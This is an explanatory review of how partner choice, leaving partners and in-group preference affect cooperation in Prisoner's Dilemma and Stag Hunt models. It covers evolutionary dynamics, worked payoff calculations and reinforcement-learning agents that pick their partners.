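# Cooperation and In-Group Preference Among Learning Agents That Choose Their Partners

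## Choosing partners, cooperating and favouring one's own group: the basic ideas

Partner choice is any ability an agent has to select, refuse, keep or leave the agents it deals with. Biologists study it in animals, economists study it in people, and much recent work studies it in computer programs that learn. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a population of such programs. In each round, every program sees what the others did in their most recent game and picks one of them as a partner. The two then play a single game in which each either cooperates or defects, and each receives a payoff that depends on both moves. Each program adjusts its behaviour only to raise its own total payoff, with no instruction to be kind or fair.

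An agent in this population can gain more immediately by defecting, but the others will see it and may choose different partners. Cooperating gives up that gain but makes the agent attractive both to other cooperators and to agents looking for someone to exploit. The population might end up full of cooperators, full of defectors, or divided into groups that rarely interact. If the agents also have visible marks, such as colours or names, the groups may come to match those marks. Researchers use the theory of partner choice to try to predict which of these outcomes will occur, and to determine whether agents that keep to their own group do so because they favour it or for some other reason.

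### Two games

Anastassacos and colleagues used a game called the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each number in the table below is the payoff to the agent whose move is shown on the left.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

Defecting earns an agent exactly 1 more than cooperating, whatever its partner does. It gets 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If both agents therefore defect, they get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) requires only that the payoffs follow the order T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector.

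The Stag Hunt takes its name from a story by Rousseau, which Skyrms (2001) retells in *The Stag Hunt*. Hunters can catch a deer only if each stays at his post, but a passing hare may tempt any of them away. With the payoffs used in *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021), the table for this game differs from the first table in one number.

| Stag Hunt | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
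|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 1 |

Defecting against a cooperator now earns 1 instead of 4, so an agent does best by matching the action it expects from its partner. If *p* is the chance that the partner cooperates, cooperating earns 3*p* on average and defecting always earns 1, so cooperating is better when *p* exceeds one third. The obstacle to cooperation is doubt about the partner, since an agent gains nothing by defecting against one that reliably cooperates.

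Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the social contract*, uses David Hume's example of a rowing boat to distinguish the Stag Hunt from the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, two men sit side by side with one oar each. The boat goes in circles if only one of them rows, so each wants to row provided the other does. The game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma if the men sit one behind the other, each with his own pair of oars, and both are very tired and able to camp where they are. Both would like to be across the lake, but each prefers not to row whatever the other does.

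Skyrms argues that in a large population whose members meet at random, any reasonable process of adaptation leads to universal defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while in the Stag Hunt either behaviour may win, depending on the starting mix. Defectors stay ahead in the Prisoner's Dilemma because random pairing gives them the same mix of partners as cooperators. With half the population cooperating, cooperators get an average payoff of 1.5 and defectors 2.5. If cooperators met only cooperators and defectors only defectors, the averages would be 3 and 1. Skyrms concludes that every explanation of cooperation in a true Prisoner's Dilemma, whether it appeals to kinship, group selection or repeated play, relies on individuals who behave alike meeting more often than they would by chance.

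This pattern is called assortment. Its usual measure, assortativity or *r*, is a cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator minus a defector's chance of meeting one. Random pairing gives 0 and complete sorting gives 1. If cooperators meet cooperators 70% of the time and defectors meet them 30% of the time, *r* is 0.4. How high *r* must be for cooperators to do better than defectors depends on the payoffs. In many models the modeller fixes *r* in advance, but under endogenous matching it results from the agents' own choices of partner.

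### Evolution and learning

In an evolutionary model each agent has a fixed type, and types that earn more become more common, through offspring or through imitation. The standard equation is the replicator dynamics, in which a type's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. With two types, and a share *x* of cooperators, the rate of change is

*x*(1 − *x*) × (cooperators' average payoff − defectors' average payoff).

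With the payoffs above and random pairing, the bracket on the right equals −1 at every *x* in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so even a population with 99% cooperators moves towards defection. In the Stag Hunt it equals 3*x* − 1, so a population moves to full cooperation if more than a third of its members cooperate and to full defection if fewer do.

Reinforcement learning happens within a single agent, which repeats the actions that have earned it more. The programs of Anastassacos and colleagues use a method called Q-learning, in which each agent keeps an estimate of what every action is worth in every situation. After acting, the agent moves that estimate a small step towards the reward it received plus the best it expects from the next situation. For example, if the estimate for defecting is 2, the agent earns 4 by defecting, and the step is one tenth of the difference, the estimate rises to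 2.2, ignoring later rewards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it acts at random 5% of the time when playing and 10% of the time when picking a partner. Without this exploration, it might never find out what cooperation brings. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* points out that such learners don't know they are playing a game and have only their rewards to go by.

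Learning in one agent and selection in a population can follow the same equation. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) sets out a theorem that Börgers and Sarin proved in 1997 about a simple learning rule, which raises the probability of an action in proportion to the payoff that followed it. As the steps become very small, an agent using this rule follows the replicator equation over any fixed stretch of time, with the probabilities of its actions taking the place of the shares of types in a population. For some other learning rules, exploration adds a term to the equation that acts like biological mutation. The match is exact only for particular rules, and for plain Q-learning it is an approximation.

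Learning also differs from evolution because it changes the agents themselves rather than which agents are in the population. Selection acts on a type's total payoff, which automatically includes any loss from partners leaving, but a learner has to connect that loss with the defection that caused it. Learners also disrupt what others have learned, because the partners an agent has adapted to are adapting as well.

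The speed of learning can differ as well. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, studied learners that adjust the probabilities of their actions directly, a method called policy gradient. If *x* is one agent's probability of cooperating, the factor *x*(1 − *x*) enters the equation squared. At *x* = 1%, squaring reduces it from about 0.01 to about 0.0001. An agent that almost never cooperates will therefore change very slowly, even where cooperating would increase its reward.

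### Material payoff and utility

The numbers in the tables are material payoffs, which are what an agent actually gains. An agent acts to maximise its utility, which may differ from its material payoff. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a selfish agent, whose utility is its own material payoff, an efficient agent, whose utility is the sum of both partners' payoffs, and an agent that simply prefers a certain action, whatever its outcome.

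In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the two payoffs add up to 6 if both agents cooperate, 4 if one does, and 2 if neither does. An efficient agent's utility is this sum, so it always cooperates, getting 6 rather than 4 against a cooperator and 4 rather than 2 against a defector. When it is paired with a selfish agent, which defects, it gets a utility of 4, the most it could get with this partner, but a material payoff of 0, while its partner gets a material payoff of 4. Selection depends on material payoff, so an agent can maximise its own utility while its type dies out.

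In these models, preferences shape behaviour, behaviour determines material payoffs, and those payoffs determine which preferences spread. When agents can choose their partners, preferences also influence who meets whom. Our efficient agent would earn a much higher material payoff if it could find others like itself.

In reinforcement learning, the reward that the programmer defines takes the place of utility. Anastassacos and colleagues set this reward equal to the material payoff. They contrast this with earlier experiments whose designers gave agents an added preference for more equal outcomes, or rewarded them for influencing others. When designers add such terms to the reward, some of the resulting cooperation is due to those additions.

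### Three explanations for the same meetings

In a hypothetical population of fifty blue agents and fifty orange ones, colour is only a group marker and has no effect on payoffs. All the blue agents happen to cooperate, all the orange agents happen to defect, and a pair forms only if both sides agree. An observer would see blue agents dealing with blue and orange with orange, round after round.

The agents may be ignoring colour altogether. Suppose each accepts partners with a record of cooperating and rejects the rest. If the blue agents cooperate and the orange agents don't, blue agents will accept only one another, leaving the orange agents to pair among themselves. This is assortment by behaviour, and it separates the agents by colour only because the two colours behave differently.

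The agents may also be unable to see records, or may not use them, and choose by colour only because blue partners have cooperated in the past, without valuing the colour itself. Economists call this statistical discrimination. The term comes from work on hiring, where an employer who cannot observe an applicant's ability relies on a visible trait that has been associated with it.

Alternatively, each agent may have an in-group preference, meaning that it prefers its own colour and chooses partners because they belong to its group. This is narrower than what Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues call taste-based discrimination, an intrinsic preference for one group over another, which can also favour a group the agent does not belong to. Researchers use terms in this area loosely. Wang and Wu note that some authors use "parochialism" to mean a preference for favouring one's own group, while others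 use it to mean hostility towards other groups.

Statistical discrimination and in-group preference are both reasons for choosing a partner, and either can produce assortment, which is a pattern in who meets whom. We therefore cannot tell which reason produced it from even a complete count of who met whom.

Adding an orange agent with a long, visible record of cooperating can distinguish in-group preference from other reasons for choosing blue partners. Agents that sort by behaviour accept the orange agent. So do statistical discriminators, if they can see and use its record, because the record predicts its behaviour better than its colour does. Agents with an in-group preference still choose a blue partner when the two are equally reliable, and if the preference is strong enough, they choose a blue partner who is less reliable.

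Hiding the records helps distinguish behavioural sorting from statistical discrimination. Between a blue stranger and an orange one, an agent that judges only by behaviour has no reason to prefer either, while a statistical discriminator chooses the blue one. Rejected offers help distinguish seeking a cooperative partner from preferring one's own group. Orange agents that want a cooperative partner, and judge by records or by colour, will keep approaching blue agents, who refuse them, while orange agents that prefer their own group will approach other orange agents from the start.

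A learning agent may start judging partners by colour while colour is reliable, and continue even when better information is available. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues found something close to this in agents they trained on a simulated boat race. A single refusal of a known cooperator is therefore weak evidence of a preference for one's own group. The evidence is much stronger if the agent still refuses after long experience of a population in which colour predicts nothing, particularly if refusing leaves the agent worse off.

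### How models represent partner choice

*Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* recounts that early models of reciprocity paired agents at random for repeated play and gave them no way to switch partners. That setting favoured strategies that answer defection with defection, such as tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Partner choice lets an agent respond to defection by switching partners instead, but models differ considerably in how much control agents have over whom they play with.

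In the population of Anastassacos and colleagues, partner choice is one-sided because a selected agent cannot refuse to play. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) uses the same rule, with reputations to guide the choice and ten rounds of play with the selected partner. One-sided selection can bring an agent with a good record more games, but it does not protect that agent from defectors, which are free to pick the most dependable cooperator available.

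Mutual consent closes this gap. In *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues let agents choose and refuse partners according to the payoff they expected from each. Most populations evolved to almost full cooperation. But where agents tolerated little defection, or where refusal and isolation reduced payoffs only slightly, some populations became what Ashlock and colleagues call wallflower ecologies, in which every agent is isolated. *Modeling Endogenous Social Networks* raises a different concern, that choice-and-refusal models explain conditional cooperation, whereas research on cooperation originally aimed to explain unconditional altruism. This concern seems right, and it applies to most work on partner choice.

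Wang and Wu also require consent but leave out the search for partners. They examine stable outcomes, in which no agent gains by acting differently within its match and no two agents would both gain by leaving their partners to pair with each other. This approach makes possible a general theory for any finite symmetric two-player game, but the theory does not describe how agents reach a stable outcome.

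In network models, each agent has standing links to several neighbours and chooses partners by dropping one link and forming another. In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games on the network with punishment* (2017), an agent rewires only if the change raises its payoff, and the modeller can vary the speed of rewiring. Speed also matters in the Stag Hunt, where Skyrms reports from joint work with Robin Pemantle that even naive reinforcement learners form cooperative associations, provided the network is fluid enough.

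An agent can also decline to play. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an optional Prisoner's Dilemma in which the payoff for opting out is between those for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. If that payoff is 2 in the table above, opting out is better than defecting against a defector, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium.

The simplest form of partner choice is the option to leave, which requires no information about strangers. In the model in *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025), partners play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and either may leave after any round. Some pairs also break up by chance. Everyone without a partner enters a matching pool, where new pairs form at random and agents don't know each other's past behaviour. Agents control whom they play with only by staying or leaving, but this is enough to sort the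 population. Under the out-for-tat rule, a pair stays together only if both partners cooperated in the last round. Pairs of cooperators therefore last while all other pairs dissolve, so defectors make up a larger share of the pool than of the population.

Leaving a partner punishes that partner as well as letting the one who leaves escape. Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, observe that being deserted has much the same controlling effect on a partner as a defection in a repeated game. But cheats can also leave, so they can defect on a trusting partner and then start again with someone who doesn't know about them.

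## How the power to leave a partner makes cooperation pay

Suppose an agent that cooperates loses *c* and gives its partner *b*, while an agent that defects loses nothing and gives nothing. Two cooperators then get *b* − *c* each, and two defectors get 0 each. In a mixed pair, the cooperator gets −*c* and the defector gets *b*. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the four payoffs are 2, 0, −1 and 3, each 1 less than in the Prisoner's Dilemma table above.

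A cooperator pays *c* in every round and receives *b* whenever its partner cooperates. On average it therefore earns *b* times its chance of meeting a cooperator, minus *c*. A defector earns *b* times its own chance of meeting a cooperator. The difference between those two chances is the assortativity *r*, so cooperators earn more than defectors exactly when

*r* × *b* > *c*.

In our example, *r* must exceed one third. Biologists call this inequality Hamilton's rule, where *r* is genetic relatedness. Relatives tend to have inherited the same behaviour, so cooperators that live among relatives meet other cooperators. In Graser and colleagues' model, partner choice produces the same effect among strangers.

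The condition is this simple only because defecting saves the same amount, *c*, whether the partner cooperates or defects. In the Stag Hunt, the amount depends on what the partner does, so the *r* that cooperators need also depends on how common they are.

Agents can raise *r* without trying to. A cooperator that follows out-for-tat leaves a defector because it would lose another 1 by staying, and stays with a cooperator because it will gain another 2 in the next round. Pairs of cooperators therefore outlast other pairs, which raises *r*. Leaving has to depend on what the partner did, because *r* would remain at 0 if every agent always stayed or always switched.

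### Searching in a fixed pool

The effect is easiest to calculate if the pool of possible partners never changes. Suppose a share *p* of the pool cooperates and an agent plays *k* rounds. A cooperator draws a new partner after each round until it finds another cooperator, and then stays with that partner. A defector draws a new partner after every round, because cooperators leave it and it loses nothing by leaving another defector.

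If the cooperator met only cooperators, it would earn *k*(*b* − *c*). Each round with a defector costs it *b* compared with that total. It is still with a defector in round *n* only if its first *n* draws were all defectors, which has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Adding these probabilities over the *k* rounds gives the expected number of rounds it spends with defectors, and its expected total is

*k*(*b* − *c*) − *b* × [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ].

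The defector expects *k* × *b* × *p*. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues give the cooperator's formula as the payoff of a "visual reciprocator", an agent that picks strangers by colour, cooperates with them and leaves those that defect. They apply it to a Stag Hunt, but it also holds for the Prisoner's Dilemma, because an agent that always cooperates never receives the payoffs for defecting.

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the two formulas give these totals, with *r* averaged over the rounds played:

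| Rounds | Cooperators in the pool | Cooperator's total | Defector's total | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 17.0 | 15 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 10% | 2.4 | 3 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 90% | 19.7 | 27 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.75 | 3 | 0.13 |

The cooperator comes out ahead only in the first row, the only one in which *r* exceeds one third. When cooperators are scarce, it spends most of its ten rounds looking for another. With only two rounds, it has too little time to benefit from a good partner after finding one.

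In the third row, where almost the whole pool cooperates, a defector loses little when its partner leaves, because the next one will probably cooperate too. Over ten rounds, the cooperator does better only if cooperators make up between about 11% and 60% of the pool. The upper limit rises a little with more rounds but never passes two thirds, because above that share a defector averages more than 2 a round, which is the most a cooperator can earn.

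Russell and colleagues derive a more general version of the two-round case. Their agents also draw replacements from an unchanging population, but each agent cooperates with its own probability, from 0 to 1. Over two rounds, cooperating gains only if *b* times the variance of those probabilities exceeds 2*c*. In our example the variance is 0.25, so *b* times the variance is 0.75, while 2*c* is 2. The defector came out ahead by the difference, 1.25, in the last row of the table. Since this variance can't exceed 0.25, *b* would have to be more than eight times *c* for leaving to work over two rounds, though longer encounters can only help. This two-round requirement is stricter than the factor of four that the paper mentions.

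The variance in how often agents cooperate matters because leaving a partner is useless if the next one will cooperate just as often. If every agent cooperates half the time, an agent that leaves its partner won't find a better one.

Russell and colleagues also tried the reverse rule, under which a pair stays together only if both partners defected. Over two rounds, this gives cooperation exactly the same advantage as out-for-tat. The reverse rule keeps defectors paired with each other, which lowers their chance of meeting a cooperator by the same amount, although it does nothing to keep cooperators together.

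### When lasting pairs empty the pool

Real pools change because cooperators who find each other leave them. Suppose 50 cooperators and 50 defectors are paired at random. On average, 25 of the cooperators get cooperating partners in the first round. Those 25 stay with their partners, so the pool for the second round holds 25 cooperators and 50 defectors. Anyone in it has only a one-in-three chance of drawing a cooperator.

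Including the pairs that stayed together, about 67% of cooperators have a cooperating partner in the second round, compared with 33% of defectors, so one round of leaving has raised *r* from 0 to one third. By the third round, the shares are 75% and 25%, and *r* is one half. The shrinking supply of available cooperators also hurts cooperators who are still searching, but they can stop once they find a cooperating partner, while defectors have to keep searching every round.

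*Leave and let leave* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo, 2014) presents an evolutionary model of conditional dissociation, in which agents stay with or leave a partner depending on what the partner did. Each agent either always cooperates or always defects. It also has fixed rules for whether to stay after its partner cooperates and whether to stay after its partner defects, which makes eight possible strategies. After each round, every agent has the same chance of dying. Newcomers replace the dead and, apart from a small share of mutants, copy the strategies of agents in proportion to their latest payoffs. Agents can't switch to defection in response to a partner's defection, so they can only punish a defector by leaving.

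Izquierdo and colleagues prove that, whatever the mix in the pool, no leaving rule earns more than staying with cooperators and leaving defectors. This holds for defectors as well as cooperators. The most successful defectors in the model stay with any cooperator that doesn't leave them, and they leave other defectors immediately.

In simulations with 400 agents, 5% mutation and our payoffs (plus 1), cooperation almost disappeared when agents lived for 5 rounds on average and became common when they lived for 50. One long-lived population started with only naive cooperators, who never leave a partner. Defectors soon invaded and exploited them. As the naive cooperators died out, the defectors had fewer victims, and agents following out-for-tat then took over by staying with one another.

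Defectors never vanish. With an average life of 20 rounds and very rare mutation, the formulas in *Leave and let leave* put defectors at about 9% of the population but 39% of the pool. Cooperators meet cooperators in about 94% of their rounds, and defectors meet them in 61%. The difference is one third, the level at which *r* × *b* equals *c*, so both kinds of agent earn the same and neither spreads. If defectors became rarer, the pool would contain more cooperators and defectors would earn more than cooperators.

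This balance exists only if pairs of cooperators last long enough. For payoffs of this kind, the minimum in the model simplifies to an average of ((*b* + *c*)/(*b* − *c*))² rounds per cooperating pair. That is 4 rounds when *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, and 9 rounds when *b* = 2 and *c* = 1. An average life of about 7.5 rounds is enough for pairs to last 4 rounds on average, since a pair ends when either partner dies.

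Reaching the balance from a population of defectors is harder than staying there. With 5% mutation, cooperation can persist once lives average 9 rounds, but the population becomes cooperative from every starting point only once they average 38. With 1% mutation, this second threshold rises to 182 rounds. This is likely because rarer mutation leaves fewer cooperators among the defectors, and cooperators need to find one another before they can form lasting pairs. However, mutation also reduces the share of pairs that cooperate. In the simulations with lives of 20 rounds, 68% of pairs cooperated during the cooperative periods, while the calculation for very rare mutation predicts 86%.

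### Defectors that hit and run

Izquierdo and colleagues show that adding one more elaborate strategy to the eight upsets the balance. An agent of this new type defects in the first round, stays only if its partner also defected, and then cooperates as long as its partner does. It earns what a defector would against an out-for-tat agent or an ordinary defector, but two agents of the new type go on to cooperate with each other. The new type therefore does better than ordinary defectors and can replace them.

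The strategy comes from Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2009), which analyzes repeated play with an option to leave and puts no limit on how agents may respond to their current partner. Its most important result, as Graser and colleagues explain, is that no equilibrium has everybody cooperating from the first round of every partnership. If everybody did, a mutant could defect once, leave, and do the same to the next partner, earning 3 in every round while everyone else earned 2.

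Cooperation can survive if new partnerships begin with defection. When everyone defects in the first round with a new partner and cooperates afterwards, a hit-and-run defector must go through a round of mutual defection with each new victim. If pairs rarely break up by chance, the defector earns 3 every second round, or 1.5 per round on average, while players who stay earn almost 2. With *b* = 1.5, lasting cooperation brings a smaller gain, and the defector is at a disadvantage only if there are at least three such opening rounds. Economists call this opening the trust-building phase. Graser and colleagues admit that the label fits awkwardly, because partners build trust by staying together, not by defecting.

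So the freedom to leave prevents some of the cooperation that is possible without it. For example, tit for tat can be an equilibrium when partners have to stay together, but never when they can leave, because it cooperates in the first round. To see whether the option to leave does more harm than good, Graser and colleagues simulated populations of 100 agents with and without it. The agents could evolve practically any strategy, including ones that punish defection by defecting. The researchers kept *c* at 1 and varied *b* from 1 to 6 and the chance that a pair survives each round from 1% to 95%.

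Cooperation was at least as high with the option to leave at every combination, and 42% higher on average. The 42% depends on stopping at *b* = 6, as Graser and colleagues note, and would be smaller over a wider range. The direction of the effect is more reliable, and it held when they changed how mutation worked.

One reason is that leaving helps a population escape from universal defection. When everyone defects, leaving after each round doesn't affect payoffs, so a strategy that defects and leaves can become common by chance. A mutant that stays after the first round can then recognise its own kind, because nearly every other partner leaves. Their leaving doesn't lower the mutant's payoff, and any partner that stays is probably another mutant, with whom it then cooperates. This route works even when partnerships tend to be short. Without leaving, populations usually escape through defectors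 that would reciprocate if someone else cooperated first, which requires longer partnerships.

Leaving can also make cooperation harder or easier to overturn. Graser and colleagues compare two strategies that both defect once and then cooperate. One punishes a later defection by defecting for as long as the pair lasts, and the other punishes it by leaving. Suppose *b* = 3 and a pair has an 80% chance of surviving each round. A lone permanent defector then averages about 0.48 a round among agents that punish by defecting, because it can exploit each partner only once and then gets nothing until the pair ends. Among agents that leave, it averages about 1.33, because it can move on to exploit someone else. Members of either population average 1.6, so the defector does worse than they do in both cases, but by much less when they punish by leaving.

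As defectors become more common, the comparison changes. The agents that leave form lasting pairs, and defectors returning to the pool are mostly paired with each other. If *b* and the survival chance are high enough, this second effect is stronger. In direct competition, leaving does better than punishing by defection unless defectors are so numerous that both strategies are already losing to them.

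These findings support the optimistic claim that leaving makes cooperation more common, under a much harder test than was possible with the eight-strategy model, but they also show that leaving doesn't produce full cooperation. No mixture of finitely many strategies is permanently safe, as Izquierdo and colleagues had also proved for long lives. When everyone cooperates, agents that have lost the ability to punish do as well as the rest and can spread by chance, after which defectors take over. The simulated populations kept falling back into complete defection, and even at the most favourable setting, cooperation averaged 78.5% over the long run.

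### Choosiness and rewired networks

*The coevolution of choosiness and cooperation* (McNamara, Barta, Fromhage and Houston, 2008) gives agents two evolving traits. As Graser and colleagues describe the model, one trait is how generous an agent is, and the other is how much generosity it requires from a partner to stay. Agents can't retaliate by giving less. Otherwise the model makes much the same assumptions as Graser and colleagues' own.

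When more agents are choosy, a mean agent loses more partners, so choosiness makes generosity advantageous. Choosiness, in turn, benefits an agent only if partners differ, because otherwise an agent that leaves loses time and ends up with the same sort of partner. Russell and colleagues express this requirement as a variance. If selection made everyone equally generous, agents would gain nothing by being choosy, and nothing would then stop meaner agents from spreading. Choosiness therefore stays worthwhile only if a steady source of variation, such as mutation, keeps partners different.

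Agents in a network can also leave partners by rewiring their links. Izquierdo and colleagues list Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts's *Cooperation prevails when individuals adjust their social ties* (2006) among the studies in which an exit option promotes cooperation on networks. In networks, unlike in the pair models, partner choice can affect how many partners an agent has. Graser and colleagues suggest that this might strengthen the effect of exit on cooperation, because cooperators could keep several partners and defectors could end up with none.

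A cooperator with four cooperating neighbours gets 2 from each game and earns 8 a round. A defector gets 3 from each game with a cooperator, but earns only 6 a round if it has lost all but two of its cooperating neighbours. The condition *r* × *b* > *c* compares average payoffs per game, so when the number of games varies between agents, cooperators can earn more in total even if the condition fails. In most of these models, though, agents have to treat all their neighbours alike, so a cooperator can't defect against one neighbour alone. If it is linked to a defector, it must either keep cooperating at a loss or cut the link.

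### Search costs and mistakes

Finding a new partner usually takes time or effort, and defectors have to do it more often because they go through more separations. Izquierdo and colleagues find that, for this reason, delays in finding a partner don't change their conclusions, even though delays might discourage leaving and so protect defectors. Defectors also need more replacements in the fixed pool. When half the pool cooperates, a cooperator needs about one replacement partner in ten rounds and a defector needs nine. When only 10% cooperate, the cooperator needs 5.5 on average and the defector still needs nine. The defector was ahead by 3 to 2.4 in that case, but subtracting 0.2 for each replacement would reduce the totals to about 1.2 for the defector and 1.3 for the cooperator.

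This argument assumes that cooperators keep leaving defectors no matter how much they lose by doing so. Khodarinova and Webb, in *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, analyse agents that can end an association and live alone, and find that this option helps cooperation only if the payoff for living alone is neither too high nor too low. If the payoff is too low, agents will stay with a bad partner, so the threat to leave doesn't deter defection, and if it is too high, they have little reason to form partnerships.

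Ashlock and colleagues observe that defectors in a large population may escape punishment by moving from partner to partner, while those in a small one risk isolation. In most models of leaving, the population is large and strangers know nothing about each other, which suits these roving defectors best. Reports about past behaviour would make it harder for them to find new partners, so these models probably understate how well partner choice can support cooperation where such information circulates.

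Mistakes are a more serious problem for out-for-tat, because an agent following it leaves after a single defection. Suppose that each agent means to cooperate but defects by accident 5% of the time. Both partners then cooperate in 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of rounds, so the pair lasts about 10 rounds on average. With 1% mistakes it would last about 50.

Ten rounds is well above the 4 that the eight-strategy model requires when *b* = 3, so mistakes alone wouldn't ruin cooperation there, but they add to the other causes of separation. If agents also live for only 20 rounds on average, a cooperating pair lasts for about 5.4 rounds, and if they live for 10, it lasts for about 3.7, which is too short. With *b* = 2, pairs need 9 rounds, so a 5% mistake rate would leave them barely above the minimum even if no agent ever died. An agent could make its partnerships last longer by overlooking a first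 defection, but every defector it met would then exploit it for a second round.

Graser and colleagues assume that agents make no mistakes. In *Repeated prisoner's dilemma with errors and option to leave*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Boyd (2025) add mistakes to a model with 162 strategies, in which agents respond to the last round by cooperating, defecting or leaving. They report that when few pairs break up for outside reasons, cooperation is significantly greater and more robust with the option to leave than without it. With moderate rates of error and experimentation, the classic strategies that never leave, such as tit for tat, almost disappear. This is good evidence that mistakes don't cancel the advantage of being able to leave, at least where partnerships could otherwise last.

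In an experiment with people, by contrast, players who could leave their partners cooperated less than players whose pairs ended only by chance. *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation* describes 264 university students who played the Prisoner's Dilemma with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1. In one control group, each pair had a five-in-six chance of continuing after each round, and the players had no say. In another, everyone changed partners after every round. The remaining students played under the first group's rules but could also choose to leave. Over 60 rounds, cooperation averaged 72% in the first group, 56% among the students who could leave, and 32% among those who always changed partners.

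The students cooperated clearly more when they could leave than when they were constantly reshuffled, but less than when they had no choice. In the simulations of Graser and colleagues, the option to leave never lowered average cooperation. The difference may arise because those averages cover very long runs in which populations repeatedly fall into defection, and much of the benefit of leaving comes from getting out again. The students played for about 40 minutes. If most of them were willing to cooperate from the start, they had little to gain from a way out of universal defection, while anyone who wanted to exploit a partner and move on could do so at once.

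## What reinforcement learners do when they can pick partners

In the early experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, where agents choose partners based on the partners' last move, agents with only their own rewards to learn from discovered that cooperating increased those rewards. The evolutionary models of leaving don't settle whether such learners would discover this.

### From defection to tit for tat

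Each agent in the experiment has two neural networks that learn separately. The picking network takes in the last action of every other agent and estimates each one's value as a partner. The playing network takes in only the current partner's last action and chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Picking a partner brings no reward, so the picking network has to learn from the games that follow. After every episode (a block of rounds), the agents discard their stored experience because it describes opponents that have since changed.

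An agent sees only its partner's last action, so it has four possible strategies: always cooperate, always defect, copy that action (tit for tat), or do the opposite. Tit for tat is slightly unusual here because the agent copies its partner's last move against anyone, so it can punish a defection that harmed another agent.

Over 14 runs, the populations went through the same four phases on average. At first the agents learned to defect. They couldn't yet tell good partners from bad ones, so their picks were close to random and a cooperative record brought no extra games. By about episode 2,500 they had become better at picking agents that had just cooperated, but most then defected against those partners. Mutual defection fell steeply and was replaced by exploitation, in which one agent defects and the other cooperates.

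Exploitation began to fall at about episode 5,000, as agents learned to defect against partners that had just defected and to cooperate when a cooperator picked them. From about episode 7,500, mutual cooperation rose steadily along with the number of tit-for-tat agents. By episode 10,000, mutual cooperation was the most common outcome, and 90% of picks went to agents that had cooperated in their last game. After about 15,000 episodes, the population had mostly settled. Tit for tat was the main strategy, and a large majority of games ended in mutual cooperation.

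As a control, Anastassacos and colleagues paired the same kind of agents at random. These agents quickly learned to defect and never stopped, so the cooperation in the main experiment depended on the agents' ability to choose their partners.

A simple calculation shows why accurate picking matters so much. Suppose half the agents always cooperate, half always defect, and none explore. Each agent makes one pick per round. If the picks are random, each agent also receives one pick per round on average, and so plays two games. If everyone picks a cooperator, each cooperator receives two picks, one from a cooperator and one from a defector, while defectors receive none. With the experiment's payoffs, the average totals per round are as follows.

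| How agents pick | Cooperator's total | Defector's total |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 5 |
| Always a cooperator | 6 | 4 |
| Always a cooperator, with every payoff 1 lower | 3 | 3 |

In the second row, cooperators do better without help from assortment. A cooperator meets another cooperator in two of its three games, while a defector meets a cooperator in its only game, so *r* is minus one third. The defector earns 4 per game and the cooperator 2, but the cooperator earns more in total because it plays three times as many games.

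The third row shows that this advantage depends on the exact payoffs. In the game that Anastassacos and colleagues used, an exploited cooperator gets 0, which is no worse than not playing. If every payoff is 1 lower, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a cooperator now loses 1 each time a defector picks it. The two totals are then equal, and cooperators fall behind if they make up less than half the population. Tit for tat reduces this problem because an agent that defects against a known defector avoids the loss. Still, the calculation suggests that one-sided picking would give cooperation a much weaker start in a game where being exploited is worse than not playing.

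### The cost of punishing

A defector that picks a tit-for-tat agent gets a payoff of 1 instead of 4. It can't avoid these agents, because one that has just cooperated looks the same as an agent that always cooperates. Tit for tat makes exploitation less rewarding, which pushes other agents to cooperate.

However, the punisher's own last action is now a defection. Other agents see the defection but not the reason for it, so they are less likely to pick the punisher in the next round. Any tit-for-tat agent that does meet it will defect against it. Suppose an agent with a good record is usually picked by one cooperator per round, which is worth 3. Punishing a defector immediately earns it 1 instead of 0, but it may lose the 3 in the next round. It restores its record only when it cooperates again.

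Agents that always cooperate avoid the losses that come from punishing defectors, but they benefit when others punish. Anastassacos and colleagues were surprised to find that these agents earned the most in the third phase, yet most agents went on to adopt tit for tat. An evolutionary model would tend to favour the strategy that earned more, so punishers would become rarer.

The difference is probably due to what a learner can observe. It never sees another agent's reward, so it can't copy a more successful neighbour. It compares only its own two actions, and against a partner that has just defected, defecting brings an immediate reward of 1 and cooperating brings 0. The lost picks come later and are hard to trace to the punishment that caused them. Cooperation is usually harder to learn when actions are hard to connect with delayed results, but here that difficulty may have kept punishment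 common enough to protect cooperation.

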